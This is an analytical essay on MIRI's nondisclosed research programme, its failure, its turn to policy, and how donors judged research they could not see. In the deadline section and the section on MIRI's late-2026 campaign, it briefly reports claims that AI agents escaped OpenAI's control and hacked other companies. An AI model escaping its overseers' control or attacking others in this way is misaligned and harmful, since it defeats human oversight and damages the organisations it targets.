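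Some of the optimism in MIRI's earlier updates may have come from their purpose, since the 2018 update was partly a recruitment pitch and the 2019 update was an appeal for donations. However, MIRI told donors in 2019 that progress was disappointing, and its plan to keep hiring suggests that its leaders believed what they wrote.

Some of the programme's ideas may have survived. Bourgon said MIRI might carry its theories and insights into future plans in a different form, but he did not announce any release of code or notes. Fallenstein, whose earlier work had led to the programme, was still a research fellow at MIRI in 2024, according to its tax filings, which give no details of Fallenstein's work.

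### The tiling agents paper

Soares claimed one concrete result in 2018. He wrote that while concentrating on the new research, he "stumbled across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem", the agent foundations problem of how an AI system that acts only on proofs can approve a successor as strong as itself. He mentioned the solution as an example of unexpected connections between different parts of MIRI's work. It was therefore a by-product of the closed programme and did not achieve any of its three aims.

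It is difficult to say how much the 2018 solution added, because MIRI already had partial ones. MIRI's *New report* (2014) describes a proof by Fallenstein and Soares that certain agents of this kind can approve successors like themselves, provided they can prove that their environment has some convenient properties. Soares then showed that environments described by certain causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what, meet the requirement. The 2018 solution may have removed such restrictions or replaced them with milder ones. Removing them would be a much larger achievement, but readers would need the proof to know whether it did.

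Soares said a paper on tiling agents would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." In its fundraising post that November, MIRI (2018) listed several recent results in agent foundations and called them relatively small compared with two forthcoming papers, Soares's and one on inner alignment by Hubinger and four co-authors. The inner alignment paper came out in 2019 as *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

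Soares's paper was still forthcoming when MIRI published *2018 in review* (2019) in May 2019. In that review, MIRI warned readers not to confuse the paper with a public result by MIRI researcher Sam Eisenstat, which solved a version of the tiling problem for agents that are uncertain about mathematics. MIRI gave the area that includes tiling a 1, its lowest rating, for progress in 2018, after predicting a 2. The rating may not reflect a loss of confidence in Soares's solution. An unpublished proof would probably not have counted, since MIRI's 2017 forecasts on the same scale covered only its public-facing work.

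MIRI did not mention the paper in its December 2019 or December 2020 updates, although both included long lists of written work. The paper does not seem to have come out since. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page, which collects the forum's posts on the subject, includes explanations by Soares from 2013 and 2015 and posts by others as late as 2024, but apparently not his solution.

Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI for years and left in 2024, was looking for people to work on tiling that November. His *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) describes an existing result by Eisenstat, which he calls limited and hopes to improve on significantly. Demski, a former colleague of Soares with a strong interest in the subject, seems not to have been building on Soares's solution, which is a weak reason to doubt that it settled very much. The reason is weak because Demski was working on a different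 version of the problem, in which agents use logical induction rather than relying only on proofs, and because he may not have felt free to discuss unpublished work.

Soares intended to publish the paper and said it was delayed because he was not putting much time into writing papers. He did not say he was holding it back because it was dangerous. By saving time on exposition, MIRI seems to have deprived outsiders of their best chance to check a result from those years.

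## MIRI's explanation of the failure and its turn to policy

Nate Soares did not know why the closed programme had largely failed. In December 2020 he suggested that MIRI might have carried out the work badly, that the domain might be inherently too difficult, or that the underlying theory might be flawed. He did not mention keeping the work private as a possible reason.

If he was right to leave it out, the programme may have been a reasonable bet that lost. A research project with a one in ten chance of success will usually fail even if everyone does their job well, so its failure is little reason to blame their working conditions.

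### Three possible causes

The clearest evidence of poor execution would be another team taking up the same theory, organising the work differently and getting much further. In its 2020 update, MIRI reported that many people there hoped to rescue the projects, perhaps by finding and correcting mistakes in how they had approached the research. MIRI (2024) wrote that it had supported the 2017 research on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022, but reported no recovery. This is only slight evidence against poor execution as the whole explanation, because the later effort had fewer people and Soares and Yudkowsky had turned their attention elsewhere.

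MIRI also changed how it worked during the programme's last year, which gives another hint. In March 2020 it largely moved out of Berkeley because of the pandemic, and many of its researchers lived and worked together in small groups in rural areas, where they felt research went faster. Feedback came sooner, and they put more effort into experiments that could change their plans. The biggest change of plan that followed was to move away from the closed programme.

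This suggests that the earlier arrangement was slow to show researchers when something wasn't working, which would be a failure of execution. But when they switched to a way of working they thought was better, they gave up on the research instead of fixing it. That is more likely if the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong.

To show that the difficulty of the domain was to blame, one would want to see other capable people start from different ideas and fail as well. There is some evidence of this. The leading AI systems of 2026 are still neural networks trained by gradient descent, the method MIRI hoped to replace. Evan Hubinger, whose public research at MIRI had been an exception to the 2018 policy, now leads alignment science at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. He wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according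 to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.)

However, MIRI cannot easily rely on other groups' failures. It thinks most alignment researchers have worked on topics largely unrelated to the core difficulties, or have assumed those difficulties away. If so, very few people have attempted the problem MIRI cares about, and the rest of the field's record is weak evidence of how hard that problem is.

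Soares and Yudkowsky seem to have moved towards this explanation. By January 2024, both believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at humanity's current level of intelligence. They thought people should first find ways to make humans smarter, for example by uploading (running a human mind on a computer), and leave alignment to the smarter humans. If the problem is beyond anyone alive today, we would not expect a team of about 20 to have solved it. This explanation also reflects least badly on the people who tried, and outsiders cannot check it against the unpublished work.

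Soares did not report a proof that the approach could not work, or an experiment in which the code did exactly what the theory required and still gave a bad result. Those would be the best evidence of a flawed theory, so he and his colleagues had probably seen slow progress and no decisive refutation.

These causes are hard to separate. If the theory contained a subtle mistake, every experiment based on it would be difficult to get working, and the engineers might reasonably blame their own code or the difficulty of the problem. Someone would have to examine the theory and the experiments together to find the actual cause, and only people at MIRI could do that.

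### Whether secrecy could have contributed

Soares's failure to name secrecy is some evidence that it wasn't the main problem. He knew the research well, and he had written about the policy's likely drawbacks in 2018, so he knew what to look for. MIRI was also thinking hard about its working conditions at the time, and its 2020 update discusses remote work, shared housing and whether to leave the San Francisco Bay Area. If MIRI's leaders had thought nondisclosure was holding the research back, this would have been a natural place to bring it up. Instead they mentioned that most of MIRI's other research was also nondisclosed by default, and they did not propose to change this.

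But secrecy could have contributed to two of the three causes Soares did name. MIRI had expected the policy to reduce scientific feedback and make recruiting harder. A flaw in a theory tends to last longer if fewer people examine it, and a project may be badly executed because the right engineer never heard about it. Even if Soares was right that the theory was flawed, an outside critic might have told him so in 2018. He also had no public version of the programme to compare it with.

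The 2020 update also weakens some of the evidence for the policy. In 2018, Soares had supported it with reports from closed retreats, where researchers said they could think more freely because nobody would share the conversation. In the update, MIRI observed that small research retreats in general seem to produce an unusual number of productive conversations. It presumed that much of this came from their being new and short, though it suspected other reasons too. Some of the freedom that researchers felt at the closed retreats may therefore have come from being on a retreat rather than from the promise of privacy.

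### The deadline argument

Soares was more definite about why he and Yudkowsky had stopped than about why the research had gone badly. They stopped partly because they felt they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard they thought alignment was. Soares wrote that the field was "working under a deadline". He argued that if a line of research is going slowly enough, it is better to give it up and look for one with a real chance of shaping the first AGI systems.

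If the closed programme had been on course to produce a usable alternative to gradient descent in 2040, for example, a mathematician who only wanted to understand the subject should have carried on, but a group that expected AGI in 2030 should have stopped, because other people would have built AGI some other way before 2040. Soares's verdict that the project had "largely failed" therefore depended on his forecast for AGI as well as on the research. He might have called the same progress slow but encouraging if he had thought AGI was 50 years away.

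This complicates using the programme as a test of freedom from publication pressure. Critics of that pressure usually say that hard problems need years of work without visible results. MIRI's researchers did not have to produce papers, but they still had a deadline, and their leaders gave up on the main project less than four years after it began and about two years after announcing the policy.

On the other hand, Soares had predicted that the policy would make MIRI's research significantly faster. If the work was still too slow two years later, that is at least some evidence against his prediction, though the work might have been even slower if done in public.

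The pace of AI progress since 2020 suggests that Soares was right to worry about time. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. By September 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI's leaders and Nvidia's chief executive were talking openly about AGI's arrival.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe AI agents that in 2025 could automate hours of programming work. By the summer of 2026, agents had escaped from OpenAI's control and were hacking other companies. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares now thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

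If AGI is arriving about now, MIRI had roughly six years left when it scaled the programme back. It would have needed to get the concrete results it was still waiting for, develop them into a general method for building AI, and persuade companies to use that method instead of the ones they had already spent enormous sums on. MIRI seems very unlikely to have managed all this in six years, even if the theory was sound.

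The deadline was a good reason to expect the closed programme to fail, but a weaker reason to expect that leaving it would do much good, since that depended on finding something better to do. In 2020 MIRI's research leaders were pessimistic about most other alignment proposals too, and they found no technical plan that they wanted to make the organisation's new focus. They eventually chose policy, which MIRI called "very unlikely to save us", though it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to do so.

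### Sabien's defence of the bet

Duncan Sabien judged the research more favourably in a comment on MIRI's 2025 fundraising post on the EA Forum. A reader had asked which of MIRI's failures were justifiable given what it knew at the time. Sabien answered that he thought "the research push of 2020/2021" was absolutely the right bet, but that it had "resulted in (essentially) nothing". He described it as an ambitious project with many people working on a speculative idea that had a chance of being amazing. He said he was giving his own opinion as an employee and not speaking for MIRI.

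Sabien probably meant the closed programme, but his dates don't fit it well. The programme began in 2017, and in December 2020 MIRI announced that it was scaling the work back. His description does fit, because the programme was ambitious and speculative and was MIRI's largest focus, and MIRI's spending peaked in 2020. In its own history, MIRI mentions no other research push of that size and says that it supported research only on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. Sabien may have been thinking of the programme's last and busiest phase, or of one of the experiments that staff moved on to afterwards.

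If he meant the closed programme, "essentially nothing" is harsher than Soares's assessment in 2020, when MIRI still hoped to save something from the work. Five years later, Sabien did not mention any results from it.

It can be reasonable to call a failed project the right bet, depending on how likely success looked beforehand. Sabien said that people at MIRI tend to be about right when they estimate a project's chance of working. MIRI published no such estimate for the closed programme, so outsiders cannot check this. Soares's confidence in 2018 suggests that MIRI had come to see the programme as rather more than a long shot.

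Sabien also drew general lessons from MIRI's projects. He thought a project had a chance only when someone with a clear and ambitious vision was in charge, and that small, clear projects succeeded more often than large or vague ones. He admitted that these lessons were not very useful, but they suggest an ordinary reason for the programme's failure, since it was MIRI's largest project and Soares had called it "blue sky" research. Sabien did not list secrecy among the lessons.

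### From regrouping to public writing

MIRI had no new plan when it announced the failure and was considering whether to house several research approaches or commit to an entirely new one. In a status update at the end of 2024, MIRI said that it had begun to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and to turn to communications and governance in 2023.

In the years between, MIRI looked for more promising plans, discussed AI risk with people outside the organisation, and helped to set up a shared workspace for other safety groups. It also wrote up many of its background views, and much of this writing was extremely pessimistic. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he did not see a way out "through hard work alone". On 1 April 2022 he announced, ostensibly as an April Fools' joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three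 Unsettled Questions*). He published *AGI Ruin* the same year.

MIRI's leaders now spent a good deal of time explaining their thinking to outsiders, which Soares had treated as a distraction in 2018. They mostly explained why they expected disaster and kept the technical work from the closed programme private, so the new openness did not reverse the 2018 policy.

### The change of priorities

In MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, Malo Bourgon explains why the institute changed its priorities in 2023. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models that first powered ChatGPT, were more impressive than some people at MIRI had expected. They now found it more plausible that someone could build a dangerous AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms, and they had even less hope than before that anyone would solve alignment in time.

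The public and policymakers also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote an article for *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new AI training runs, and it was the magazine's most viewed page online for a week. Later that year the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

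Bourgon became chief executive that autumn and Soares became president. In December Bourgon was one of sixteen people invited to a US Senate forum on AI risk. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened the forum by asking everyone how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. In his *Written statement* to the forum, Bourgon (2023) still described MIRI as a research nonprofit that studied the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe.

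That description was soon out of date, because in January 2024 MIRI said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its main goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. It would continue some alignment research, but it doubted that this would succeed in time unless governments slowed AI development.

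MIRI also started a technical governance team to work on the technical side of regulation. Harlan Stewart announced it in the April 2024 newsletter, MIRI's first since July 2022. The team began with two people, Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and hoped to have five to eight members by the end of the year. Its planned work included studying the weaknesses of AI companies' voluntary safety policies and advising governments.

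In May, MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy with the blunter aim of convincing the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) worldwide. MIRI's main audience was policymakers, but it also wanted to reach the general public and technical experts. It considered discussions with experts important for "putting ourselves on trial", because it thought only they could hold it to a high enough standard.

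This is very different from its attitude in 2018, when Soares expected researchers to do better without having to defend their ideas to outsiders. The two views can be consistent, since an early research idea may need protection from critics, while a public claim that AI will kill everyone should face as many of them as possible. But MIRI was acknowledging that it needed outside experts to test its thinking, and the closed programme had very little outside testing.

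Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a bestseller. That December, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years but fell short of its $6 million target. It raised $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds, according to its own list of updates. A year earlier, MIRI had wondered whether the donors who had funded its alignment research would also fund its new work.

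### MIRI's position in late 2026

MIRI now describes a much broader failure than Soares did in 2020. On its website, MIRI says its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether until someone has solved alignment. This judgement of failure covers more than twenty years of work, most of it unrelated to the 2018 policy.

More people inside the AI industry now share some of MIRI's worries. In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a way of deliberately pacing AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has since proposed a law against superintelligent models. These events support MIRI's 2023 belief that its message had an audience, though pacing development is a much weaker demand than stopping it.

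In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign with a partner called Don't Panic, including a film that MIRI planned to show in cinemas. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, lists seven terms that AI companies have supposedly signed the public up for. The first is that AI systems are already escaping the companies' control. In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong reader rcc (2026) complained that the advertisement neither defines superintelligence nor explains why it would threaten anyone. Another reader thought the advertisement seemed fine because many people already distrust AI companies.

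### What the turn to policy implies about secrecy

MIRI tried working in private, failed, and now spends most of its effort on talking to the public. Its stated reasons for the change are that too little time is left and that people are more willing to listen. Neither reason concerns the effect of publishing on research, so the change does not show that the 2018 policy was a mistake.

MIRI also lost hope in other groups' alignment research, including that of groups that publish a great deal. In its 2024 status update, it said that research "both at MIRI and in the larger field" had gone far too slowly. If the turn to policy is evidence that closed research doesn't work, it is also evidence that open research doesn't work.

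The failure of the closed programme probably contributed to the turn to policy. If Soares and Yudkowsky had been making exciting progress in 2023, they would have had a strong reason to continue, however receptive the public was. But anyone who already knows the programme failed learns little more about it from the turn, and should not count the turn as a second failure.

In January 2024, MIRI said it was expanding its research team partly to communicate better about its results, which is one small sign that it wanted to be more open about its research. It did not say that poor communication had made the earlier results worse.

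### Objections to the turn

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme, disagreed with the decision, and MIRI included her dissent in a footnote to the January 2024 update. She accepted that MIRI could help with communications and policy in the short term, but thought its advantage over other groups in the medium to long term was in research. She wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and hire more people for experimental work.

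Thiergart wanted research that would help regulators set safety standards, and technical arguments strong enough to persuade government scientists and the people who run AI companies. She expected more from this than from trying to win substantial regulation within one to three years. This research would have needed an outside audience from the start, so she was not asking for another closed programme. Someone could therefore agree with her that MIRI should do more research and still think the 2018 policy was a mistake.

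A commenter on LessWrong made a more basic objection to MIRI's pessimism. They estimated that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried to develop an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared similar assumptions. If they were all making the same mistake, their failures would not be independent evidence that the problem is hopeless. The commenter gave the example of physicists in the late 1800s, who spent decades looking for the ether, a substance thought to carry light. Even Lorentz and Poincaré, who had many of the key ideas of special relativity, never gave up the old picture of space and time.

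This seems right as a point about evidence, because the failure of many people who tried similar ideas doesn't show that the problem has no solution. The closed programme adds little evidence, since Soares and Yudkowsky led it and it drew on ideas that MIRI had been developing for years.

The commenter also thought that conceptual progress can be sudden. They wrote that to most of the world it often looks like someone doing "some weird thing over there" until that person presents a finished idea. They gave Newton, Darwin and Einstein as examples, and thought alignment might be solved within ten years. This argument is close to Soares's reasons for letting researchers work without an audience, and it has the same weakness as the example of Grothendieck. All three scientists were exceptionally successful, so their cases don't show how often strange ideas turn out well. MIRI could also accept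 that a breakthrough is possible and still prefer not to rely on one arriving before AGI.

The same discussion shows how much MIRI's strategy depends on that judgement about time. One commenter who defended MIRI's approach wrote that without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time, they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". Another worried that if alignment research seemed to make progress over the next few years, most people would be unable to tell whether the progress was real, and MIRI might lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings.

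People were still arguing in late 2026 about how much technical work to give up for a halt. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, agrees that safety advocates were right to put more effort into a global pause after 2023, once the public had begun to take AI seriously. But he thinks many of them have gone too far and now have no plan in case the race continues. His backup plan is for the leading safety-minded companies to pause together for as long as their lead over the others allows, perhaps only a few months, and spend that time on alignment research with the help of very advanced AI.

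## Outside assessments of work that outsiders could not see

MIRI's leaders could judge the closed programme by its research, but donors had to decide whether to fund it without seeing any. A pseudonymous reviewer called Larks, who had a background in institutional investment, tried hardest to do this in public. Every December he posted a long comparison of AI safety organisations on the EA Forum and LessWrong. He read what each group had produced that year and compared it with the group's budget, roughly as a stock analyst would.

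Larks had been a summer fellow at MIRI when it was still the Singularity Institute, and he had donated to it for many years because he thought hardly anyone else would do the same research.

### Publication as a check

Publishing takes researchers' time, but it also lets outsiders see what they are doing. Larks thought MIRI's partial move towards mainstream machine learning in 2016 was a mistake. For his 2017 review, he went through MIRI's published work and found, without needing inside contacts, that it had changed direction much less than he had expected.

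He found the quality of the work harder to judge, because the work was abstract and its value depended on accepting MIRI's long-term vision. So even in the years when MIRI published openly, its publications let him check fairly well what it was working on, but less well whether the work was good.

After the 2018 policy, donors could not learn much from the lack of papers on MIRI's new research. Suppose a donor thought the research had a 20% chance of going well. If MIRI had still been publishing normally, a good programme might have had an 80% chance of producing a convincing paper within two years, and a bad one a 20% chance. Two years without such a paper should then have lowered the donor's estimate to about 6%. But if MIRI would have published nothing in either case, the estimate should have stayed at 20%. These numbers are invented, but any other starting estimate should also have stayed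 the same. Donors had to rely on MIRI's own yearly account of its progress.

### Larks's reviews from 2018 to 2021

In his 2018 review, written a month after MIRI announced the policy, Larks said he found it "very awkward to deal with". He had understood that MIRI would add some secret research to its existing work, not that nearly everything would become secret. He knew of one earlier case, from 2010, in which MIRI had withheld something for similar reasons. As far as he knew, MIRI had never released it, and he wondered whether everyone had forgotten about it.

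He took the case for secrecy seriously. He did not want researchers to have to release dangerous ideas to raise money, and he thought that if someone had to do secret research to save the world, nobody was clearly better placed than MIRI. But if donors fund anyone who says "trust me," they will attract charlatans.

In 2019 Larks repeated his main argument from the year before. MIRI might be silent because it was doing good research that had to stay secret, but it might also have failed to produce anything worth publishing. Its researchers might be enjoying the belief that they had exciting secrets, or they might be hiding wrongdoing. Larks thought they were intelligent enough that they probably at least believed their work was important, but he added that history has many examples of "talented reclusive teams spending years working on pointless stuff".

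He also worried that if MIRI hid its best work, the field would look unproductive and attract fewer new researchers.

In 2018 Larks considered some ways donors could deal with research they couldn't see. They could rely on researchers whose moral code they understood and trusted completely, but he didn't think the staff of MIRI, or of many other organisations, met that standard. Employees might leak evidence of wrongdoing while keeping dangerous ideas to themselves. The most practical idea was for major donors to read the secret work and tell smaller donors whether it deserved support. Larks wrote that if MIRI was doing this, it hadn't told him.

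He published his donation decisions in a simple letter-substitution code so that readers could make up their own minds first. He did not choose MIRI in any of the four years.

| Review | MIRI's reserves, in years of spending | Larks's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.5 | No donation to MIRI because of its lack of disclosure; it also had a large budget and reserves |
| 2019 | 1.4 | No donation to MIRI because of its lack of disclosure; it also had a large budget |
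| 2020 | 2.1 | No endorsement of MIRI; the little it released was strong, but there had been too little tangible evidence for too long |
| 2021 | 5.2 | Gave to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to small projects and individuals |

Larks had already posted his 2020 review when MIRI announced that the closed programme was not working. On Christmas Day he added a note saying that MIRI was changing direction because its main research since 2017, which he described as agent foundations "deconfusion", had made little progress. This was wrong, or at least misleading, since MIRI was scaling back its engineering-heavy research, not agent foundations. Larks admitted that he had not had time to take in the news, but he had followed MIRI closely for years and still could not immediately say which research had failed.

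In 2021 he wrote that the failure did not significantly change his opinion of MIRI, because he had never given it much credit for the secret research. This had protected him from a bad investment, but he hadn't predicted the failure, since he would have given the programme just as little credit if it had been about to succeed.

Larks thought the Long-Term Future Fund's public disclosure had been weak, but gave it money that year because what it had told him privately was adequate. A group could therefore satisfy him without publishing, provided someone outside it saw enough to judge the work. MIRI had spent a lot of time in 2018 trying to help him understand its research, but evidently hadn't given him enough detail to persuade him.

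### Ben Pace's reply

Ben Pace, who in 2018 had thought MIRI's policy looked sensible, answered the 2019 review at length on LessWrong. He supported donating to MIRI and said he didn't worry that it would abuse its secrecy.

Pace's main argument was that MIRI had lost very little outside checking by closing its research, because it had received so little before. Most people in universities and industry had never been interested. A few informed outsiders, such as Paul Christiano, Wei Dai and Stuart Armstrong, had engaged with the work, and Pace was sad that they could no longer do so. But Christiano and Dai had basically said that they did not see why the research would work out. Pace thought they could hardly have become more negative unless they had found a proof that it would fail, and he considered it unlikely that they would find one.

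He had never relied on outside experts himself, either. He thought academia was slow and confused about AI risk, and that a field whose research is progressing is unlikely to conclude that it should stop. He trusted MIRI because he found its general view of the problem coherent and it had recognised the danger from AI early. Most of its papers had confused him. He first felt he understood what guided the research when, in 2018, MIRI published *Embedded Agency*, an illustrated series of posts about agents that are part of the world they reason about.

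Pace also thought Larks's less flattering explanations were unlikely, because MIRI had been secretive even when it had real results. It had spent almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction. This is a good argument against the idea that MIRI invented the policy to hide a lack of results. It shows that MIRI would have kept a good result quiet in 2019, but it doesn't show that MIRI had one. The only such result Pace could name was Nate Soares's unpublished solution to the tiling agents problem, and he was taking Soares's word for it.

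Pace did not think MIRI's past efforts to explain its work to outsiders had been very productive. By his rough count, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and others had spent about four years on research that he could not follow until colleagues found a clearer way to present it. They had also written many formal papers for a conference in Puerto Rico, in case a new field suddenly formed around them, but almost nobody read the papers or built on them. Pace did not mind if MIRI spent another three or four years without trying to explain itself to him.

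Pace and Larks disagreed about how to read MIRI's report that progress in 2019 had been slower than expected. Larks gave it little weight because he thought differences between organisations' reports mostly reflect how keen each is to sell itself. Pace thought a somewhat negative report was a sign of honesty, because a group trying to mislead its donors would more likely have said everything was going well.

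### How well Pace's reply held up

Another LessWrong commenter reminded Pace of Open Philanthropy's evaluations and the large grant that followed logical induction. Someone also linked to a later assessment by the foundation's Daniel Dewey, who estimated a roughly 10% chance that MIRI's foundational research would be very helpful.

Pace replied that the foundation's opinion had never mattered much to him. But the objection to his claim that outsiders had barely checked the work is serious. A few people had checked it carefully, which can be enough for a useful check. One favourable expert had helped to change how much money MIRI received.

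Larks had given another example in the review itself. Two academic philosophers had criticised functional decision theory, MIRI's theory of how an agent should choose when others can predict its choices. Larks thought their objections to the theory mostly failed, but he was convinced by their argument that MIRI's researchers had misunderstood the academic work they were criticising. He suspected that secrecy had worsened MIRI's isolation from academia. MIRI asked him to point out that a leading philosophy journal had recently accepted one of MIRI's papers on the subject, and Pace also took this as a good sign. Both the criticism and the acceptance were possible only because MIRI had published the theory.

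Pace's judgement of MIRI's honesty looks much better. A year after his comment, MIRI publicly said that its main programme had largely failed, which no outsider could have discovered. The disappointing report in 2019 was a real warning, and Larks was wrong to give it so little weight. Nothing that has come out since supports the suspicion of misconduct. It is also hard to believe that MIRI's leaders were badly deceiving themselves at the end, since they abandoned work they could have kept praising for years.

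But an honest report can still be mistaken. Soares was presumably just as sincere when he was optimistic in 2018. Pace guessed in 2019 that MIRI was "largely chugging along, but with more direction and focus" than a few years earlier. He could not have known that the main programme had about a year left.

He saw the danger. He wrote that without the candid report he would have had to act as though this large part of MIRI did not exist, because he might otherwise plan around it for five years and then hear, "Oh yeah, for the past few years we've increasingly realised this research is doomed". MIRI deserves credit for sharing the bad news much sooner than that.

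Pace also wanted MIRI to write up a few clear results over the next few years, such as the tiling solution. He thought secrecy was "pretty bad" for public discussion, and that people working on large-scale risks were going quiet for good reasons but without planning how that discussion would continue. Both he and Larks wanted occasional evidence from the research, but Pace was willing to trust MIRI until it arrived.

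### Judging a group by its public work alone

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whose alignment research MIRI funded, commented on the same review. The policy did not directly affect her, and she published most of her work. She thought it was fair to judge an organisation only by its public output, but that Larks was wrong to treat nondisclosure as an immediate disqualification. She suggested that donors could compare what MIRI published with what it spent, and treat the secret research much like a charity's administrative costs. Donors would prefer these costs to be low, but a charity where they are high can still be the best choice.

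This is a sensible rule for an outside donor, and it requires no guesses about hidden work, but it sets a high bar for MIRI. MIRI spent nearly four times as much in 2019 and 2020 as the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Larks reported a count of citations to technical AI safety research from 2016 to 2020 in which CHAI came second and MIRI third. Citations are a crude measure that favours work close to mainstream machine learning, and the count includes years when MIRI was still publishing normally. Even so, MIRI's public research would need to have been much better than CHAI's, or at least much less replaceable, for MIRI to be an equally good use of money under this rule.

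The comparison with administrative costs is also a little generous, because a charity's accountants support the work that donors can see, whereas the closed programme was MIRI's largest focus and mostly separate from what it published. Under Kosoy's rule, a donor would have paid for the programme while counting its expected benefit as zero. By 2021, Larks described his own approach in more or less this way.

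### What large funders did

Large funders were much more willing than Larks to pay for research they couldn't see. In 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended granting MIRI about $2.65 million over two years. In 2020 it recommended another $7.7 million over two years, its largest grant to MIRI. It gave MIRI $4.38 million for 2020, more than half of what MIRI spent that year and about three and a half times the yearly rate of its 2017 grant.

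The foundation gave only brief reasons. It saw the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI much as it had in its earlier write-ups, and it set the amounts by combining the judgements of a committee that advised it on grants to effective altruism organisations. It did not describe a new technical review like its 2016 one. Committee members may have known more about the closed programme than the foundation made public, but a small donor could not treat the grants as the expert endorsement Larks had hoped for.

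The Long-Term Future Fund gave MIRI $100,000 in 2020. Larks had decided to donate to the fund in 2019, so a little of his money may have reached MIRI.

By the end of 2021, a year after announcing the failure, MIRI had about $30 million in cash and pledges, though it did not hold a fundraiser that year. Larks attributed the sum to some large cryptocurrency donations.

Soares had expected donors to find MIRI harder to judge under the policy, and they did, but MIRI does not seem to have lost much money as a result. Its largest funder gave more while seeing less of the work. The programme is therefore a better test of freedom from publication pressure than it would have been if donors had stopped giving. MIRI's leaders would then have had to spend these years trying to win them back, and one could blame the failure on that.

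Larks had thought that large reserves increase the risk of a charity "going rogue", because it no longer has to convince donors of its value. MIRI did not go rogue in any obvious way. But in those years neither pressure to publish nor a shortage of money would have forced it to stop a programme that was going badly, so MIRI had to rely on the judgement of the people running it.

### The missing negative results

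When the programme ended, outsiders lost the chance to learn from its failure. A researcher who wants to build an alternative to gradient descent today can learn that MIRI spent several years on one and gave up, but not which designs it tried, which looked promising at first, or where each one failed. They might repeat the same mistakes, or avoid the whole subject because MIRI failed at it, even if only MIRI's particular approach was wrong.

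Even an unpolished ten-page account of the main ideas and the reasons for dropping each would save a later group a good deal of time. It would also let people with no stake in the answer investigate why the programme failed.

MIRI may have had a reason not to write such an account, since an abandoned idea can still be an information hazard. But this probably doesn't apply equally to every dead end, and MIRI has not said publicly how much of the work it still considers dangerous. Most of the engineers had left by the end of 2021. The longer MIRI waits, the harder it will be for anyone to reconstruct what they did, and the notes could be forgotten, as Larks thought a result from 2010 might have been.

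### A donor's request in 2025

The disagreement came up again during MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser, when a donor on the EA Forum asked for a list of what MIRI had produced and what each item had cost. MIRI had mostly turned to policy and public communication by then, so dangerous technical ideas were no longer the main obstacle to disclosure. Duncan Sabien replied that MIRI wanted room to try things that would be hard to justify in advance.

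Sabien had a point. If an organisation makes ten unusual bets and expects one to succeed, a full list will show nine failures, and some donors will hold those against it. Staff who expect this may start choosing projects that look respectable even when they fail, which would put them under a form of publication pressure even if they published no papers.

However, the donor was asking about money MIRI had already spent. A venture capital fund backs many companies that it could not justify to a cautious investor, and most of them fail. It still reports what it bought and what happened to its investors, who judge it on all its investments together. MIRI could similarly list its projects a year or two after they end, with their rough costs and a sentence on how each turned out. The list would still put some pressure on staff, though much less than having to win donors' approval before they start.

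## What researchers who worked under confidentiality report

MIRI expected its researchers to think more freely without an audience, and people who attended its closed retreats said they did. But retreats are short, and someone who works under confidentiality for a year also has to keep track of what they can say to whom. They also talk less with people who might have pointed out their mistakes.

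Very few people have described what it was like to work on the closed programme. The fullest account of confidentiality at MIRI comes from a small team that Nate Soares mentored in 2022 and 2023. A researcher who left in 2017, before MIRI announced its policy, has also written about confidentiality there.

### The team that Soares mentored

The team started in September 2022 with Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa, and grew to six people over the following months. When the project ended a year later, Kwa and several colleagues discussed it on LessWrong in *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience*.

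Soares led both Kwa's team and the closed programme, and worried that each might help advance AI capabilities, so the team's account shows how his approach to confidentiality worked in practice. It can't explain why the closed programme failed, because that programme was mostly engineering and had a larger, more experienced staff, while Kwa's team did theory.

The team first studied what Soares calls the sharp left turn, the possibility that an AI system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. It later tried to understand, in idealised form, how any mind pursues goals. Barnett had a master's degree in physics. Nobody else had more than a year and a half of research experience, and many had only been through SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers.

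The team talked to Soares for about four hours a day, one week in every six. If those were five-day weeks, that was about 20 hours every six weeks, which is a lot of a senior researcher's time. But if the team made a mistake the day after he left, it could be more than a month before he noticed. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week, which Soares said would be a greater burden on him.

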